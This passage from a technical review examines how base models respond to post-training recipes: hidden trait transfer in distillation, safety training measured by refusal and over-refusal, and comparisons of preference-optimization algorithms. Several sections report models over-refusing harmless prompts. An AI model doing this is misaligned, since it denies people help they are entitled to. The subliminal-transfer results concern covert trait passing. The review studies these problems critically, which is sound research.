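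Results for real pairs of models are less clear-cut. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student have in common, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise among those students.

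| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
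| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary for it. Every row shows some transfer, and even the 14% for Pythia and OLMo is well above the 4% or so that chance would rarely exceed. Blank and colleagues write that hidden traits don't pass between different models. These results contradict that as a general rule, although effects of two or three points would be easy to miss. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also took so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text.

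A shared base gives no advantage in another form of distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up more of the teacher's preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base. The signal is much less hidden in this setup because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names too. Tang and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the teacher's top tokens. When they left the animal names out of it, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

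Between checkpoints of a single model, the interaction takes a third form. The transfer is approximately a teacher factor (how well a checkpoint passes on a preference) times a student factor (how well a checkpoint picks one up), with a correction for how close the two checkpoints are. If the transfer *y* is just the product of the two factors, *uv*, the interaction is αβ/μ, which is the pattern Tukey's test detects, and taking logarithms removes it.

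In Yang and colleagues' grid, Qwen3 4B Thinking and its student Qwen3 4B are the one pair that probably shares a base. The student scored 2.0 points more than expected from the teacher and student averages. It also scored 2.0 points more than expected when the teacher was Qwen3 8B, which has different weights, so there is no sign that a shared base helps with openly taught mathematics.

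## One safety dataset on several base models: refusal and over-refusal

In the distillation grids, a higher score was always better. Safety training needs two scores, because improving one often worsens the other. A model should refuse to explain how to blow up a house but still explain how to blow up a balloon. Refusing the balloon question is over-refusal, which means turning down a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

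### Measuring refusal and over-refusal together

A model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing every request, including harmless ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

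Comparing base models on a single score can also mislead. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three base models on the same 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Qwen2.5 1.5B then answered 72% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, while Qwen2.5 7B answered only 34%. But the smaller model also responded safely to only 72% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the larger one. The smaller model had three passes through the data instead of four, so it may have learned less refusal of every kind.

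Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to the way training on one prompt affects another. To a first approximation, a training step that teaches refusal of prompt *x* changes the probability of refusing another prompt *x*′ by an amount

Δp(refusal | *x*′) ∝ K(*x*′, *x*),

where K measures how far the two prompts' outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and that it barely changed during fine-tuning. Refusal therefore spreads from one kind to the other. If pretraining left the two kinds further apart in one base than in another, that base should over-refuse less after the same recipe, and an experimenter could look for the difference before training.

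### Why start from base models

A released chat model has been through its developer's safety training, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested four such models, then trained the four corresponding base models on the same safety dataset. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with. Lower is better on AdvBench, which contains plainly harmful requests, and higher is better on the harmless XSTest prompts.

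| Model | Chat version: AdvBench | Chat version: XSTest | Base with shared recipe: AdvBench | Base with shared recipe: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 85 | 2 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 96 | 1 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 76 | 1 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 93 | 2 | 37 |

Mistral's chat version complied with 69% of the harmful requests and Gemma's with 3%. This gap probably came from their developers' post-training, because the four base models are within one point of each other on AdvBench after the shared recipe. Adding a safety dataset to the chat models could reduce compliance by up to 69 points for Mistral but only three for Gemma, and the difference would reflect that earlier post-training.

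Mid-training data can still include refusals, but starting from base models removes the largest known difference in earlier safety training.

### FalseReject: five bases and four data mixtures

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a dataset of 16,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a question about spotting suspicious bank deposits. They used part of it to train five base models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each base received four mixtures:

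- 12,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, which already include refusals of harmful requests;
- the same Tülu 3 examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject;
- 12,000 reasoning traces from OpenThoughts, a collection written by DeepSeek-R1;
- the same traces plus 1,300 FalseReject examples, with responses that R1 also wrote.

Every base had three passes through the data at the same learning rate. To score the results, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort each response into one of three classes. A *direct refusal* declines the request, *full compliance* carries it out, and *safe partial compliance* helps with the harmless part while withholding anything dangerous. The useful safety rate counts different classes as successes for the two kinds of prompt:

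- harmful prompts: (direct refusals + safe partial compliance) / all harmful prompts;
- harmless prompts: (full compliance + safe partial compliance) / all harmless prompts.

Claude's labels matched the majority of nine human annotators on 92.5% of 500 responses. Each table cell gives the useful safety rate, in percent, first on AdvBench and then on about 1,100 harmless test prompts from FalseReject.

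| Base model | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 + FalseReject | Reasoning | Reasoning + FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2 / 70.1 | 99.6 / 95.6 | 66.9 / 71.4 | 97.7 / 99.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.2 / 66.4 | 100 / 97.1 | 43.3 / 88.0 | 99.2 / 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.8 / 69.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 29.2 / 94.4 | 100 / 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 / 65.5 | 100 / 99.2 | 32.3 / 96.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 / 57.4 | 100 / 98.8 | 17.1 / 97.3 | 100 / 100 |

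(The published OR-Bench results aren't reliable enough to use here. They are identical for the two smallest models in both Tülu 3 mixtures, and one of Gemma's is missing.)

On AdvBench, the base models differ by 49.8 points after training on reasoning data alone, but by at most 2.3 points after training on any of the other mixtures. One possible explanation is that reasoning traces don't teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, so its response depends on what it learned in pretraining, whereas safety examples override that behavior.

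The models may differ more than their near-perfect scores show, since a model that failed on one harmful request in 200 would still have a 7% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 requests. On Sorry-Bench, a harder test, the bases range from 32.9% to 78.2% with reasoning data alone, from 90.4% to 94.7% with Tülu 3, and from 96.7% to 97.8% with reasoning and FalseReject data. So the bases do become much more alike with safety examples, even on a test where none of them reaches the ceiling.

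### Safe or merely unable to answer

The larger problem is in the reasoning column, where the smallest base has the highest AdvBench score and the largest has the lowest. That is odd if the score measures caution. A small model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't write coherently. Claude had no class for incoherent responses and was instructed to count suggestions that miss the question as direct refusals, so such a failure on AdvBench would probably count as safe.

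The harmless prompts offer a check, because there the same failure lowers the score. With reasoning data alone, Qwen2.5 0.5B failed on 28.6% of them and Llama 3 8B on 2.7%. Suppose each model is equally likely to fail on a harmful request, and leave those failures out. The share of safe responses among the rest is then

1 − (1 − AdvBench rate) / (harmless rate).

This lowers Qwen2.5 0.5B from 66.9% to 53.7% and Llama 3 8B from 17.1% to 14.8%. The spread across the five base models shrinks from 49.8 points to 38.9, so inability to answer would explain about a fifth of the original spread.

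The true share could be larger, since writing working instructions for a crime may be harder than answering a FalseReject question, or smaller, since some of the failures on harmless prompts were probably real refusals. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised the smallest model's harmless score from 71.4% to 99.6%, so its failures can't all have come from a fixed lack of ability. Reading a sample of its responses would show whether refusal or inability was more common.

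Comparing bases of similar size reduces this problem. With reasoning data alone, Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.2 points higher than Llama 3 8B on AdvBench and 3.0 to 11.6 points higher on the other three safety tests. It also did better on mathematics and general knowledge, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain its higher safety scores. This is the best evidence in the grid that some effect of pretraining persists after post-training, although each cell has only one result, so part of the gap could be training noise.

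Incoherent responses can raise or lower a model's measured over-refusal, depending on how a study counts refusals. Lu and colleagues searched responses to harmless prompts for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as compliance. Under that rule, a small model that wrote nonsense would seem to have no over-refusal, but it would probably look over-cautious if scored by the useful safety rate.

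### Differences that remain with safety data

The refusals in Tülu 3 determine how these bases respond to plainly harmful requests, but not how they respond to harmless requests that look harmful. With Tülu 3 data alone, the bases still range from 57.4% to 70.1% on the FalseReject prompts. The base model can therefore affect responses to borderline requests even when the recipe covers the clear ones.

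The ranking on harmless prompts also reverses. Qwen2.5 0.5B scores 12.7 points higher than Llama 3 8B when both are trained on Tülu 3 data, and 25.9 points lower when both are trained on reasoning data. The cause is hard to identify because the reasoning models also had longer training examples and an output limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024.

Training on FalseReject examples raises every base model's score on harmless prompts, but the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how well the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training responses all separate the safe and risky readings of a prompt, answer the safe one and urge caution about the other. The judge accepts safe partial compliance for both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that answered everything this way would score 100% on both without distinguishing them. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the training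 and test prompts by the same method, which makes the test easier for models trained on that data.

The grid also has no column for the untrained bases, so it can't show whether reasoning data made a base more or less likely to help with harmful requests.

### The same 256 refusals, rewritten

Kim and Kim made a smaller change to the recipe. A typical training refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the responses to 256 harmful requests into several versions, including the stock sentence alone, the reasons alone, and both together. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained four base models on these mixtures with identical settings. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model complied with.

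| Base model | Stock sentence only | Sentence and reasons | Reasons only | Gain from removing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 39 | 71 | +32 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 49 | 75 | +26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 44 | 68 | +24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 | 37 | 65 | +28 |

Removing the stock sentence helps every base by a similar amount. The four gains have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 4 points if we treat them as independent. Chance alone could explain why the gains differ, so these results show no sign of an interaction between this change and the base.

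The reasons-only models complied with at most 4% of AdvBench's harmful requests, so the gain isn't just a move towards complying with everything. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, they complied with 3% to 6%, against 0% to 3% for models trained on both parts. The reasons-only models may be slightly less safe, but their compliance on the same test was 0% to 2% when GPT-5.1 was the judge.

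The result also holds for other amounts of safety data and other model sizes. Kim and Kim repeated the comparison with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples on the same four bases, and with 256 examples on two smaller and two larger models. Removing the sentence raised XSTest compliance by 17 to 38 points in all 20 comparisons, including the original four. These comparisons aren't independent, because the models come from four families and were all trained on safety data from the same pool.

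Adding reasons to the stock sentence has a less stable effect, which depends on model size and the number of examples. With 256 examples, the reasons lowered compliance by 6 to 9 points on three bases and raised it by 6 points on Qwen2.5 7B. On Qwen2.5 72B, they lowered it by 11 points. With 2,048 examples, they raised compliance on all four original bases, by 2 to 19 points. A researcher who had tested only one amount of data could have wrongly attributed the increase on Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen's pretraining.

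### Why the opening sentence matters

Responses with only the stock sentence are shorter than those with only reasons, so length might have caused the difference. Kim and Kim tested this by keeping only the first sentence of the reasons, which made the two versions about equally long. Models trained on the shortened reasons still complied with 69% to 74% of XSTest prompts.

They also put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, which lowered XSTest compliance by 27 points on Llama, 20 on Mistral, 17 on Gemma and 11 on Qwen. A fixed opening can therefore cause over-refusal even if it doesn't refuse anything, perhaps because training links it to the warning that follows. On Llama, the thank-you lowered compliance nearly as much as the stock refusal did, but on Qwen it lowered it less than half as much. The bases may differ more in why they over-refuse than in how much removing the stock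 refusal helps.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to training responses whose request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". For each of five words on each of four bases, the resulting model complied less often than the reasons-only model with harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot" on Llama, compliance was 72%, compared with 88% for the reasons-only model.

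To test whether the training taught refusal or brought out an ability the models already had, Kim and Kim prompted the base models, without further training, with general safety instructions and five worked examples, three of them about harmful requests. Llama, Mistral and Gemma then complied with at most 6% of AdvBench requests. These models could already refuse under the right prompt, so the 256 training examples mainly had to make refusal the usual response. Removing the stock sentence from the worked examples raised XSTest compliance by 29, 23 and 18 points, close to the gains from removing it in training. Kim and Kim left Qwen out because it often ended its output without answering.

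### Direction and level

A result can carry over to a new base model in direction but not in level, or the reverse. For example, removing the stock sentence might still reduce over-refusal on the new base, even if the recipe no longer gives 71% compliance on XSTest.

López-Ávila and colleagues provide a clear example, although both of their starting models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (trained on R1's traces), had already been through post-training. They wrote pairs of prompts, each pair on a single political topic, with one prompt asking for facts and the other for propaganda. They then added about 5,000 of the factual prompts, with ordinary answers, to the training data. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused in a separate set of pairs.

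| Starting model | Factual prompts, before → after | Propaganda prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 → 4.6 | 90.6 → 87.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 81.0 |

Refusals of the factual prompts fell in both models, by 48 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 53 in the distilled model. Two models would change in the same direction half the time by chance, so the agreement alone is weak evidence, but both drops are far larger than the biggest difference between two seeds on this measure, 6.5 points. The final refusal rates still differ, and the distilled model refuses more than a quarter of the factual prompts. The distilled model improved more in percentage points, but Qwen3-8B improved more in log-odds (3.15 against 2.43).

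Which of two recipes produces more refusals can even depend on the base model. About a fifth of the harmful training prompts didn't produce a usable refusal at the first attempt. One recipe retried them with firmer instructions, and another attached a generic refusal written for some other prompt. With the same general-purpose data added, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of harmful political prompts under the retry recipe and 79.5% under the generic-refusal recipe. The distilled model refused 54.4% and 79.2%, respectively. The 4.7-point gap on Qwen3-8B is barely larger than the 4.1 points by which two seeds could differ, so its direction is uncertain, but the 24.8-point gap on the distilled model is much too large to be explained by seed variation.

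A reversal can also come from the method's settings. Lu and colleagues tested Surgical, which adjusts a trained model's internal activations to reduce over-refusal. It raised XSTest compliance from 73% to 81% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 66% to 93% on Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it from 79% to 72% on Llama 3 8B. They tuned the method separately for each model, and the component that encourages refusal was five times as strong on Llama, so the reversal may come from that setting rather than from Llama's pretraining.

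Claims about the level of compliance need more support because they also depend on the judge. For Llama trained on reasons alone, XSTest compliance was 71% under Kim and Kim's main judge (which counted any disclaimer as a refusal), 81% under their looser judge, and 74% according to human annotators. The choice of judge has less effect on the gain from removing the stock sentence, because a strict judge lowers the scores both with and without it. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the gains on the same four base models were 22 to 32 points, close to the original 24 to 32.

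Agreement across several model families is good evidence for the direction of an effect, which is mainly what someone choosing between two safety datasets needs to know. A developer who must keep over-refusal below 10% has to measure the rate on the model they plan to release. The paired political prompts would have met that target on Qwen3-8B but missed it by nearly 19 points on the distilled model.

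## Comparing preference-optimization algorithms on one base model

Removing the stock sentence from refusals helped every base model by a similar amount, so testing one would have been enough to estimate the effect. Researchers who propose a new preference-optimization algorithm often assume that their results will also hold across base models. They compare algorithms on one base model and recommend the one that performs best.

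Comparing algorithms on one base model can rank them for that model, but it can't show whether the top-ranked algorithm is better in general or just suits that model. It also can't show how much of the score came from pretraining.

### How each algorithm uses the starting model

Take a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*_w and a worse one *y*_l. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the start, called the reference model. Define

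Δ(*y*) = log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*),

which is positive if training has made *y* more likely, and logistic(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*).

Training with PPO has two steps. Experimenters first train a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*(*x*, *y*), by minimizing −log logistic(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)). The language model then writes its own responses, and PPO raises the average of

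*r*(*x*, *y*) − *b*Δ(*y*).

The constant *b*, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model also determines which responses the reward model scores early in training.

DPO needs no separate reward model. The model that maximizes the PPO objective is π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*b*)/*Z*(*x*), where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives *r* = *b*Δ + *b* log *Z*(*x*). Since *Z* depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, and the reward-model loss becomes

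L = −log logistic(*b*Δ(*y*_w) − *b*Δ(*y*_l)).

The loss depends only on changes from the starting model, so before the first step both Δs are zero and every pair has the same loss on every base. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, uses single responses labelled good or bad. Its losses are

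- good: λ_D [1 − logistic(*b*Δ(*y*) − *bK*)]
- bad: λ_U [1 − logistic(*bK* − *b*Δ(*y*))]

where the λs weight the two labels and *K* estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO can skip SFT if the pretrained model is good enough, while DPO always needed SFT for its best results.

SimPO drops the reference model and divides by the response's length in tokens, |*y*|:

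L = −log logistic((*b*/|*y*_w|) log π(*y*_w|*x*) − (*b*/|*y*_l|) log π(*y*_l|*x*) − *m*).

The margin *m*, usually written γ, is the lead the preferred response should have. Without a reference model, the starting model's probabilities enter the loss directly. Suppose *b* = 2 and *m* = 1. If the preferred response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the other's, the pair gets a training weight of 0.5. If it is 1.5 higher, the weight is only 0.12. Two base models can therefore learn from different parts of the same dataset from the first step, which doesn't happen with DPO.

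### Setting up the comparison

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful comparison of these losses, though it omits PPO and KTO. Its experiments and two others show why each part of the procedure matters.

1. **Use one SFT checkpoint.** ORPO, an algorithm that normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage, won 14.8% of comparisons on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 when it started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B base. After a separate SFT stage it won 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO.
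2. **Use the same preference data.** KTO can split each pair into one good and one bad example. PPO needs the pairs for its reward model, and prompts for the later training.
3. **Tune every algorithm equally.** A shared value of *b* isn't equal treatment, because the best value on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. On a summarization task, tuning *b* raised the score of one algorithm, ASFT, by 43.4 points. After tuning, the best and worst of eight algorithms were 5.4 points apart.
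4. **Control for length.** The language models that judge these tests tend to favour long answers. In Meng and colleagues' results for Mistral Instruct, the algorithm CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points on raw win rate but lost by 3.0 after AlpacaEval's length correction.
5. **Train with several seeds, and check that they differ.** Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, first got exactly 51.18% from DPO with three seeds, because the software never passed the seed to the component that orders the data. With the error fixed, three seeds averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

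### Eight algorithms on Llama 3.1 8B

For their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 208,000 conversations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied eight algorithms to the same 61,000 preference pairs. Four of the losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores (pairwise), and four score each response separately (pointwise). The table shows win rates against a GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests. The SFT model scored 2.6% before preference training.

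| Pairwise | Win rate (%) | Pointwise | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

Every pairwise algorithm beat every pointwise one, and the pairwise average was 4.9 points higher. If the grouping made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 70 random assignments. Within the pairwise group, the confidence intervals of about ±1.9 points overlap, so SimPO's lead over DPO is uncertain.

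The algorithms weren't tuned quite equally. The published search ranges included 7 combinations of settings for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and 24 to 36 for the pointwise algorithms. Trying more combinations raises the best score, so this should have helped the pointwise group and makes its weaker results more convincing.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity on unnecessary changes. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, but a pointwise loss keeps adjusting each score even when the order is already right. They expect this to matter at intermediate difficulty, where a model has some spare capacity but not enough for the extra adjustments. The results fit this explanation, since pairwise and pointwise methods hardly differed on easy summarization or when the smaller Llama 3.2 3B trained on the harder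 chat data. But unless researchers measure difficulty beforehand, they can explain almost any lack of difference by calling the task too easy or too hard.

The ranking also depends on the SFT stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 3% of the SFT data, pointwise ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO, even though the pretrained base and preference pairs were unchanged. The ranking therefore applies to the SFT checkpoint, not to Llama 3.1 8B in general.

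### Other starting models

On Mistral 7B, with the same data, every pairwise algorithm again beat every pointwise one. This is the best-supported result in the comparison. The ranking among pairwise algorithms is less stable. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, but on mathematics with Qwen2.5 it was the worst of the four original pairwise algorithms, about 1.3 points behind DPO at both 7B and 14B. The task and training data changed along with the base model, so these results can't show whether Qwen's pretraining caused the reversal.

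Those Qwen results also show that an algorithm's rank is weak evidence of the resulting model's overall quality. The 7B model scored 50.1% on MATH-500 after DPO, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the base model before any post-training, under different test settings.

Li compared algorithms on four sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct, which Qwen had already post-trained. The table shows percentage scores on grade-school mathematics. It leaves out the 3B model, whose starting score was 10.7% or 62.9% depending on how strictly the checker read the answer format.

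| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from last to first, a reversal that no rescaling of the scores can remove. SimPO's settings are a more likely reason for its poor start than model size, which is Li's explanation for the reversal. Li used *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5, so the preferred response's average log-probability had to exceed the other's by *m*/*b* = 5, making its tokens about 150 times as likely. Meng and colleagues recommend settings that require a difference of 0.2 to 0.75. With Li's settings, hardly any pair could reach the margin, and training would have kept pushing the two responses' probabilities apart in every pair.

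SimPO's win at 7B is not well supported either. When answers are read more leniently, SimPO scores about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, so nearly all of the 9.4-point gap between them under the stricter reading comes from formatting. The 7B runs also predate the seed correction, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is based on effectively one run of each.

In a separate test at 1.5B, Li ran DPO and 19 alternatives with five seeds each and found none significantly better than DPO. The test was too imprecise to support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss changes the score by only about one point. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so with five seeds and a correction for 19 comparisons, an equally noisy alternative would have to be nearly 8 points better to have an 80% chance of being detected. ORPO's measured advantage over DPO was 4.1 points. Li also compares the one point with about 50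 points for model size, but the 50 points combine the effects of Qwen's pretraining, Qwen's post-training and a change of test prompt between sizes.

Other results suggest that SimPO's advantage over DPO varies widely. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports a lead of 12.1 points on Mistral 7B, averaged over six benchmarks, but only 0.7 on a stronger model. The larger lead seems to result from a failure in DPO's training. The DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about chance, while its grade-school mathematics score matched SimPO's. The paper's proposed correction raised DPO's average to SimPO's level. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) found SimPO only 1.1 points ahead on Arena-Hard when both methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

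Sometimes the algorithms rank in the same order on every model, and only the size of the gap between them changes. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which covers algorithms that learn from ranked lists of responses, Mallows-RCPO beat PL-DPO on all four models tested, by 2.2 to 14.3 points.

### Earlier evidence from Mistral, Pythia and Llama

Meng and colleagues had presented SimPO as consistently better than DPO, by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they trained the pretrained model on public conversations and then on public preference pairs. In the Instruct set-up, they started from the developer's chat model and had it write five responses to each prompt, from which another model picked the best and worst. The table shows some of the Mistral results, in percent.

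| Algorithm | Arena-Hard: Base | Arena-Hard: Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: Base | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 16.6 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| ORPO | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| CPO | 6.9 | 22.6 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 5.6 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 24.5 |

On Arena-Hard, DPO falls from second of nine algorithms in the Base set-up to seventh in the Instruct set-up, while CPO rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation between the two set-ups is −0.18, so the Base ranking doesn't predict the Instruct ranking. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the correlation is 0.81 and the top three algorithms keep their ranks. Length may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks, because Arena-Hard's score doesn't correct for it and CPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate is five points above its corrected one.

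The Instruct set-up changed both the starting checkpoint and the preference data, so these results can't show which change reordered the algorithms. Training from both checkpoints on both datasets would separate the two effects.

A weak base model can hide differences between algorithms. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4B to 12B) and three Llama models (7B to 30B) on the same data, with identical settings except for those specific to one method. They compared DPO, two older methods and a simplified PPO that used fixed responses and rewards of +1 and −1. DPO and the simplified PPO differed significantly from the older methods only on Llama 13B and 30B, and DPO's advantage over the simplified PPO appeared only at 30B. Up to 7B, preference training added almost nothing to SFT. A study that tested only Pythia would have found no reliable difference between the algorithms.

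### PPO, DPO and the choice of data

Ai2's *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two algorithms directly and found improvements of up to 8% from better preference data and up to 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. For Tülu 3, Ai2 tried PPO, DPO and SimPO and chose a DPO variant that divides each Δ by the response's length but keeps the reference model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, later ran PPO from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. DPO had raised that average to 60.3. The best of their nine PPO runs with suitable reward models reached 60.7, but the nine runs averaged 60.1. From this checkpoint, the two algorithms perform about equally well.

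### Reward models from different starts

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it also depends on the model it was trained from. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from each of five post-trained models on each of three sets of preference data: Tülu 3's 270,000 pairs, 80,000 pairs from Skywork, and both together. They also trained reward models from two base models on the combined data. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The table shows average scores over the benchmark's six domains.

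| Start | Tülu 3 data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | not run | not run | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | not run | not run | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Every post-trained Llama starting model beat the raw Llama base, by 3.3 to 7.9 points overall, but in mathematics the base scored 61.2% and the Tülu 3 SFT model 57.9%. Qwen's Instruct model also beat its base, by 5.1 points. Qwen's raw base led Llama's by 3.3 points, but its Instruct model led by only 0.5, so comparing only the Instruct models would understate the difference between the bases.

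In the 15 cells with post-trained starts, the preference data account for 54% of the variance, the start for 34%, and the interaction and noise together for 12%. The clearest interaction involves Qwen Instruct, which is the worst start with Skywork data alone and the best with both datasets. It gains 6.5 points more than Llama Instruct from adding the Tülu 3 data, but this difference drops to 2.3 points without one domain of 102 questions with several correct answers. Each cell reports the best of several runs, and most of the tuning used the Tülu 3 SFT start, so the table may overstate that start's performance relative to the others.

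A better score on this benchmark didn't make a reward model more useful for PPO. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69 to 73, but the Tülu 3 models trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4 on the nine tasks. Reward models built from Tülu 3 checkpoints, using data that included the Tülu 3 pairs, scored 50 to 69, and the models trained with them reached 59.5 to 60.7. Llama Instruct and Tülu 3 come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch between them must have come from their post-training.

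## One recipe on successive checkpoints of a pretraining run

Llama, Qwen and OLMo differ in so many ways that crossing them with recipes can't show which part of pretraining matters. Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself removes most of these differences. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a pretraining run, and an experimenter can apply the same recipe to several of them and plot the results against the number of pretraining tokens. Each checkpoint is then a row in the table of bases and recipes.

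The plot needs to show each checkpoint's score before the recipe, *B*(*t*), and after it, *P*(*t*), where *t* is the number of pretraining tokens. A constant gap between the two curves means no interaction between the recipe and the amount of pretraining.

All the checkpoints share an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of data, which removes most of the mismatches that arise when comparing model families. But they come from a single run, so even twenty of them count as only one base model when generalizing to other base models.

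### What else changes during a run

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining. A checkpoint from halfway through a run of 3 trillion tokens therefore isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on 1.5 trillion, whose learning rate would already have come down. If a later checkpoint responds differently to a recipe, the cause could be the extra text or the lower rate. The cleanest check is to pretrain a separate model for each token count, lowering the rate to zero in every one, but this takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to continue each checkpoint for the same short stretch while lowering the rate to zero, and then apply the recipe.

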